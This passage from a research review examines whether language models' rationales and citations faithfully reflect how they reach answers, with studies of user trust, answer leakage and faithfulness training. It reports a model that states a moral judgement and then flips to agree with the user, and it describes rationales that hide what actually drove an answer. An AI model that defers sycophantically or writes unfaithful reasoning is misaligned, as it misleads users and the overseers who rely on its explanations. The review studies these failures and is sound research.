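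The number-editing test by Abbas and colleagues is a version of the first condition. Wallat and colleagues tested the second on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for RAG. In their setup, the model writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, so the citations come after the answer by design.

The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. In the lighthouse example, they might add "1924" to the end of Document 2, which is about herring boats. If the model then cited Document 2 for the date, that would suggest it was citing any document that contained the right characters rather than the one where it found the date.

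| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the same statement (%) |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12 |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57 |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55 |

These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement.

The low rate for random documents shows that Command R+ does more than match words. The two high rates are harder to interpret, because a relevant document might support the statement without the added phrase, so the model might have cited it on a second attempt anyway. Khan and Bhuyan's unedited control, described earlier, shows how much a baseline without edits can matter. Wallat and colleagues call for stricter controls and tests of more models.

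A moved citation also does not prove that the answer came from memory. The model could copy the date correctly from Document 1 and then cite the wrong source. The citation misleads readers either way, but a developer would need a different remedy for each case. Running the test on InstructRAG's student and on the same model with prompting alone would take few resources and would show whether training on rationales makes citations more or less faithful.

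### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation helps readers if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If it raises both rates equally, it only makes readers more trusting.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and published their plan in advance. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using real systems. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without source links.

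Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. The evidence for this is limited, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. If the finding holds, it matters for distillation, because a student that learns the confident style of answer-conditioned rationales but still makes mistakes might contradict itself less often, leaving readers with fewer warnings. Kim and colleagues did not study distilled models, so this is a conjecture.

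*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the study closest to the subject. The researchers recruited 125 high school graduates and showed each one eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

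One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a post-hoc explanation in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that R1's answer was correct. An answer-conditioned teacher does the same thing when the answer it is given is wrong. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
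|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Post-hoc explanation in its favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but in their own data people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with a post-hoc explanation than with none. The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) for people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the post-hoc explanation and 40.9% with arguments for and against.

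The two-sided format is still the most promising, since people accepted wrong answers least often with it. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of 7 points between two rows. The increase in acceptance of right answers is better supported than any change for wrong ones. The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence on wrong answers, and it found that explanations do harm in those cases.

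Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the post-hoc explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and R1's own reasoning in only 56.5%. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the post-hoc explanation for an answer R1 had already produced, so it was not a record of how R1 reached that answer.

People also judged R1's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the reasoning unhelpful.

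### Which errors readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied errors within explanations. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one kind of error in the others. Participants reported whether they saw an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

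| Planted error | People who reported an error (%) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4 | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0 | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest for readers to notice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. But the result suggests that readers would also overlook the gap in the answer-conditioned lighthouse rationale, since someone who has not studied Document 3 has no reason to expect a discussion of 1919.

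People who noticed a planted error in the explanation gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as people who read an explanation without one. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the AI's moral verdict (0.82). People have their own opinions on moral questions, so agreement may matter less for a factual question, such as one about a lighthouse.

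When explanations used confident wording such as "it is evident that", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when the wording was hedged. These averages appear to include the intact explanations, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. The wording had no clear effect on trust. The drop in error reports is another reason for concern about the medical student models described earlier, whose hedging hardly changed as their steps became less accurate.

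Automated checkers also miss omitted steps more often than contradictions. Six models that can read images found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps, but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised their detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the intact explanations. A developer who filters training rationales with a language model would probably catch contradictions but miss many omitted steps.

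Other remedies change the interface. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, reviews several. Showing uncertainty has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, and highlighting by confidence has helped people catch errors. Withholding the direct answer also reduces over-reliance, but it often takes more time and does not reliably help people decide when to rely on the AI.

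### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also seem good simply because it names the right answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing people explanations without the questions. People still picked the correct option 43% of the time with explanations from CoS-E, the dataset that Rajani and colleagues collected, and 78% of the time with those from ECQA.

An explanation is supposed to lead to its conclusion, so giving away the answer is a fault only when the explanation does nothing else. For the question "where will a cheap book be found?", one CoS-E explanation is "discount shop retail shop". The researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 44.8% gave away the answer without adding any background knowledge, and only 11.6% added any.

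They also trained T5 models on the two sets to write new explanations. These models saw the question and options but not the answer. Human judges compared the models' explanations with the human-written ones on 120 questions.

| Explanations | Give away the correct answer (%) | Add background knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, written by people | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| CoS-E, written by T5 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
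| ECQA, written by people | 89.2 | 62.6 |
| ECQA, written by T5 | 64.2 | 41.7 |

(The judges were more generous about background knowledge than the researchers who sorted CoS-E by hand.)

The people who wrote the human explanations knew the answer, so an option they favoured was nearly always correct. T5 did not have the answer, and its explanations may favour a wrong option just as firmly. When another model answered the questions with no explanations in training or testing, it scored 57.0%. With human explanations in both, it scored 78.5% for CoS-E and about 97% for ECQA. With T5's explanations in both, it scored only 44% to 46%. The human explanations had helped largely by passing on an answer their writers already knew.

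Explanations do help when they have real content. On the 59 questions where a CoS-E explanation added background knowledge without giving away the answer, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9% after training with only 5% of the explanations. Current student models write far better explanations than T5, which is now an old model, but students of answer-conditioned teachers face the same train-test mismatch.

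### Ratings described as faithfulness

Researchers sometimes report readers' ratings as evidence of faithfulness. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), people rated four kinds of text used to train student models: the program's traces and R1's reasoning, both compared earlier, as well as summaries and post-hoc explanations. To produce the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a question with R1's reasoning and answer, and a prompt that began "You have answered the question correctly" and asked it to explain.

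| Statement or question rated from 1 to 5 | R1's reasoning | Summary of it | Post-hoc explanation | Program's correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People clearly found post-hoc explanations easier to read than raw reasoning. The study groups the ratings for gaps and consistency under "faithfulness", but they measure how complete the text seems and how well it fits the facts. A reader could give full marks to a trace that had no influence on the answer. Participants rated the training texts, not the student models' later outputs, and they did not have to decide whether an answer was right.

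In *CSRP*, Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a student model to correct Chinese text, using rationales from the model Qwen-Plus that name the error in a sentence and justify the correction. They report that 95.2% of a sample of 1,000 rationales were "linguistically faithful", meaning that at least two of three doctoral researchers accepted them. The researchers judged whether each rationale identified the cause of the error, gave a complete explanation without invented rules, and matched the correction.

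These are sensible checks of accuracy and completeness, and the raters agreed well with each other. But the raters saw only the text, so they could not observe what produced the correction. The paper is also inconsistent about how the teacher worked. According to the main text, the teacher was given a correction and explained how to reach it from the faulty sentence. According to an appendix, it received only the faulty sentence and proposed its own correction, which the researchers then compared with the answer key. If the main text is right, the rationales were answer-conditioned, and the teacher did not find the corrections by the reasoning it wrote.

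Tian and colleagues also cite results on difficult sentences, where the full system found and fixed 31.2% of errors, compared with 24.5% for a simpler model. The simpler model also lacked other parts of the training, including reinforcement learning, so the difference cannot be attributed to faithful rationales. In a better comparison from the same paper, removing only the rationales lowers the main score from 45.45 to 42.64. The rationales therefore improve the corrections, but only an intervention like those described earlier could show whether the student's own rationales are faithful.

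## Can training tie the rationale more closely to the answer?

Training can make a student's answer depend more on its rationale, and it can teach a model to mention particular influences that developers know how to test for. No method has produced rationales that include everything that influenced an answer. Because ordinary fine-tuning rewards only imitation, researchers have changed what they reward, either in the student or in the teacher. The student-side studies measured faithfulness in some form, but the teacher-side studies measured only accuracy.

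### Teaching a student to follow its rationale

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) divided the work between two models. GPT-NeoX, an unmodified 20-billion-parameter model, wrote a rationale for every answer option without knowing which was correct. A model with under a billion parameters then read the rationales and chose an option. It received rationales for all the options because a single rationale often reveals its answer, which would have left the smaller model with nothing to decide.

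The smaller model could still ignore the rationales and answer from patterns in the question. To discourage this, Wang and colleagues also trained it on damaged rationales, which they either hid completely or filled with random words. For these, they softened the training target:

> target = (1 − *ε*) · (all probability on the correct option) + *ε* · (equal probability on every option)

With four options and *ε* = 0.2, the target for the correct option falls from 1 to 0.85, and the target for each of the others rises from 0 to 0.05. The model learns to be less confident when the rationale is missing or garbled.

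On four sets of commonsense and science questions, the method improved both accuracy and a measure of faithfulness. But a model can learn to be less confident when given random words and still not learn to follow an argument. The method also assumes that GPT-NeoX will struggle to write a sound rationale for a wrong option, yet in the lighthouse example the rationale for 1919 would be quite convincing.

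A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the known answer more directly in *SCOTT*. They had examined 100 GPT-3 rationales and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. In one of their examples, the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Given the answer "no", a teacher model wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, which is true but irrelevant.

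Their remedy, contrastive decoding, favours words that become more likely when the teacher sees the correct answer *a* than when it sees a wrong answer *a*′ or none:

> *G*(*w*) = log [*P*(*w* | *Q*, *a*, *c*) / *P*(*w* | *Q*, *a*′, *c*)]

Here *w* is the next word and *c* is the text so far. A word that is equally likely with the correct answer and the wrong one gets no bonus, while a word that is three times as likely with the correct answer gets log 3. Human judges rated 100 rationales from each version of the teacher. The average score for how well a rationale supported the answer rose from 0.48 to 0.63 (out of 1) when the teacher contrasted the correct answer with a wrong one, though the judges agreed only moderately.

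The student, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, learned from these rationales and from examples in which the teacher wrote a rationale for a wrong answer as if it were correct. The student had to give that wrong answer after reading the rationale. A student trained this way on the lighthouse question would have to answer 1924 after one rationale and 1919 after another, so it could not rely on the question alone.

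To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues had another model predict the student's answers with and without the rationale:

> faithfulness score = accuracy of predictions with the rationale − accuracy without it

Training on wrong-answer rationales raised this score and left the student about as accurate as before. But a rationale can raise the score just by naming the student's answer, which makes the answer easy to predict whatever caused it. The researchers got better evidence by correcting the student's rationales. Its accuracy then improved more than that of less faithful students, so its answers did depend on the text.

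Contrastive decoding favours the words that depend most on seeing the answer, whereas the skeleton method tries to reduce that dependence. A student without the answer should find these words hard to predict. *SCOTT* tested only questions with short rationales, so it does not show whether contrastive decoding would damage long reasoning in mathematics.

### Rewarding rationales that predict behaviour

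Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, start from what the model does instead of from the correct answer. Their training repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question twice, once with a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and once without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the model answers without the cue.
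3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

Suppose the model answers 1924 to the lighthouse question, but 1919 if the user adds "I think it was 1919". A rationale about the harbour lamps would mislead the simulator, unlike one stating that the documents support 1924 but the model will defer to the user.

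Something similar happened in one of the paper's examples. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving and suggests that it was not. After training, OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it was not wrong. The training led the model to state that it was deferring to the user but did not stop it from deferring.

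Hase and Potts scored the simulator by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of cue-driven answers it flagged and the share of other answers it correctly left unflagged. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator flagged 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw the answers but not the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. With instructions alone, the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version, even with the best prompt.

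The rewritten reasoning is produced with hindsight, like an answer-conditioned rationale. But its writer knows from measurement that a cue changed the model's answer, whereas an ordinary answer key doesn't show what caused an answer.

The benefits were narrow:

- **Cues against an option.** When a cue told Qwen3-235B that an option was wrong, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%.
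- **Ordinary changes to a question.** The researchers also made more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least". Before training, reading the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points on two datasets. Afterwards it improved accuracy by 2.4 points on one and 3 on the other. On two more datasets, the model's answers became easier to predict but its reasoning did not become more informative.
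- **Transfer.** Training did carry over to new cues and new datasets, but not between cues and ordinary changes to a question.

The training usually cost 1 to 2 points of accuracy, which Hase and Potts expect developers could recover by also rewarding correct answers.

### Rewarding a teacher for a useful explanation

The strongest case for using a known answer comes from Sakana AI. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher a problem and its written solution, then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that a student model could learn from.

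The reward has two main parts. *H* measures how likely the student finds the known solution after reading the explanation. *D* measures how unnatural the explanation looks to a student that has not seen the solution:

> reward = *H* − 3*D*
>
> *H* = average over solution tokens of log *P*(token | question, explanation, earlier solution tokens)
>
> *D* = average over explanation tokens of Σ_w *T*(*w*) log [*T*(*w*) / *S*(*w*)]

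*T*(*w*) is the probability that the teacher, given the solution, assigns to *w* as the next token, and *S*(*w*) is the probability that the student assigns to it without the solution. Two small extra terms penalise the least likely solution token and the largest single gap between teacher and student, so one incomprehensible step is still penalised in a long explanation.

Suppose an explanation of the lighthouse question opens with 1924. The teacher assigns this date a probability of 1, but the student assigns it only 1/2, so the token adds log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit to the sum that *D* averages. If the explanation first quotes Document 1 and rejects 1919, the student's probability for 1924 might rise to 0.95, and the token would add only 0.07 bits. The teacher therefore does better by stating the answer only after the student could have reached it.

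Cetin and colleagues trained students on a teacher model's explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. They compared these students with others trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 that another language model had tidied. R1 is nearly 100 times the size of the teacher and had to find the answers itself. The students in this table have 7 billion parameters.

| Training text | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Average (%) |
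|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| R1's reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Explanations, without *D* | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

The row without *D* shows why the penalty matters. Without it, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Copying makes the solution very likely but teaches the student nothing, and the student did worse than the untrained model.

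The explanations' lead over R1's reasoning is small, at one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and about nine questions on GPQA-Diamond. But they also beat R1's reasoning on average with a 32-billion-parameter student (73.2% compared with 71.5%), and by larger margins when students of either size trained on only 1,000 examples.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of seeing the solution, because the two teachers differ in size and training. A closer comparison used a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained to solve problems unaided. After a further round of reinforcement learning, its students averaged 38.6%, or 43.9% if another model had first tidied the teacher's text. Students of the teacher that saw solutions reached 50.5% after the same training. Seeing a known solution seems to help a small teacher that cannot solve hard problems.

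The reward can also help choose between explanations. Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had their teacher write 16 explanations per problem, ranked them by reward, and trained one student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of over 0.89. Training on the top-ranked set alone produced 90% of the gain from training on R1's reasoning, so a developer could use the reward as a filter without training a teacher.

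The recipe still depends partly on reasoning written without seeing the answer, because the teacher first trained briefly on examples from R1. It also needs written solutions, but many RAG question sets have only short answers.

Cetin and colleagues measured the students' accuracy, but not whether their rationales were true or faithful. The reward does not check for truth. *D* penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability, so a false statement that the student already rates as likely receives almost no penalty. A student model for medical questions that confuses two classes of drug could therefore be given an explanation with the same mistake.

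### Self-distillation with the solution in view

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same quantity *D* to move the student towards the teacher, rather than the teacher towards the student. The teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the solution, and it never writes a rationale.

With this method, Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 59.8% with fine-tuning on written solutions. The 64.8% averages the best score on each competition, taken from different points in training. The average at the end of training was 63.4%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that selecting scores this way inflates results, and that a single question on a 30-question competition changes that competition's score by more than three points.

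If the gain comes from the solution, it should disappear when the teacher is given the wrong solution or none. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. The original method pairs a teacher in reasoning mode with a student in direct mode. The table gives averages on the same competitions.

| Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested in reasoning mode (%) | Student tested in direct mode (%) | Student in direct mode, taught by a direct-mode teacher (%) |
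|---|---|---|---|
| The problem's own | 65.0 | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Untrained model | 63.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

The correct solution made no useful difference. The large gains in direct mode came from a teacher in reasoning mode, which taught its students to write long reasoning even in direct mode. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports the same pattern in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and calls it "reasoning arbitrage". These gains are therefore not evidence that a model learns from explaining a known answer.

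A related method for programming shows the teacher a successful attempt and any error messages. Its original evaluation used the same problems as its training, with some new test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the training problems from new ones. Qwen3-8B's score rose 18.4 points on new test cases for the training problems but fell on new problems, so the student had mostly learned the training problems.

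Kim and colleagues found greater harm in a model that already reasoned at length. Self-distillation with the full solution shown cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Showing a shorter solution caused a smaller loss. They again attribute the drop to the loss of uncertainty words. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this explanation. That study trained models on 800 of their own correct responses, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Training on confident rationales can apparently lower accuracy even when the model wrote them without seeing the answer.

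The harm may also grow as training continues. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the teacher's useful guidance dominates at first, but as the student approaches the best it can do without the solution, training increasingly teaches it to link particular questions to particular answers. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found a more reassuring result on TauBench, a test of tool-using assistants, where students' responses did not reveal the teacher's extra information more often as training went on. But a student can memorise a link between a question and its answer without mentioning the teacher's information.

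Researchers are now varying the information they give the teacher. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution with the structure of the problem-solving, which is similar to the skeleton method. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a full solution with a bare answer, a hint about the method, a solution to another problem and no solution. Studies of rationales for RAG would benefit from the same controls.

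### Treating a reconstructed rationale as a proxy

Some developers have a model's final answers but no record of its reasoning. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has another model write a first-person rationale from the question and the finished answer, to use as training text. They call the result a proxy, which may omit what influenced the original model, and say its faithfulness "must be tested rather than assumed".

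Their pipeline includes several checks:

- **Leakage.** The rationale must not announce the answer before deriving it or mention how it was produced.
- **Length.** By default it must be at least as long as the original answer.
- **Consistency.** Its final answer must match the reference answer.

They call a rationale that is structured, self-contained and free of such leaks "auditable", and acknowledge that this is weaker than faithful.

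Even "auditable" overstates how well these rationales can be checked. The prompt requires the writer to say which approaches it considered and abandoned, although the writer has no record of the original model considering any. A cleaning step then removes remarks about how the text was reconstructed, though an auditor would want to see them. If a rationale still contains leaks after several attempts at cleaning, the pipeline keeps the uncleaned version and records the problem. The length rule can also encourage padding, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

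The controlled test in *RECAST* used a single mathematics problem to confirm that the software ran from beginning to end. *RECAST* trained no student, so it offers no evidence on accuracy or faithfulness. Its warning about proxies is still worth applying to InstructRAG and MedReason, whose rationales also come from a known answer.

### What a closer tie leaves out

An answer can depend on a rationale that leaves out the answer's main cause, as the hidden note in the lighthouse case showed. *PINTO* and *SCOTT* strengthen the link between the rationale and the answer, but they do nothing to make the rationale mention the note.

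Tying answers more closely to rationales can also make the answers less accurate. The medical student model's rationales contained many false steps, and if its answers had depended more on those steps, more of the answers would probably have been wrong. Developers who want answers to follow rationales therefore also need to make the rationales accurate.

Counterfactual simulation training can expose the note's influence, but only if developers think to remove the note and compare the answers. A model's answer may also depend on the order of the documents, a phrase in the question or a habit from training, and nobody can list every such influence in advance. The poor results for cues that point away from an option suggest that training on one kind of influence may not reveal even a closely related one.

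Someone checking a RAG answer mostly wants to know whether it came from the cited document, so a full account of its causes may be more than they need. Hase and Potts's method could be adapted to that question by having a model answer with and without Document 1, or with the document's date changed, and rewarding rationales that let a simulator predict the difference. They did not test it on retrieved documents. A model trained this way could still omit other causes from its rationales, but the training would have tested whether what they say about using Document 1 matches what the model does.
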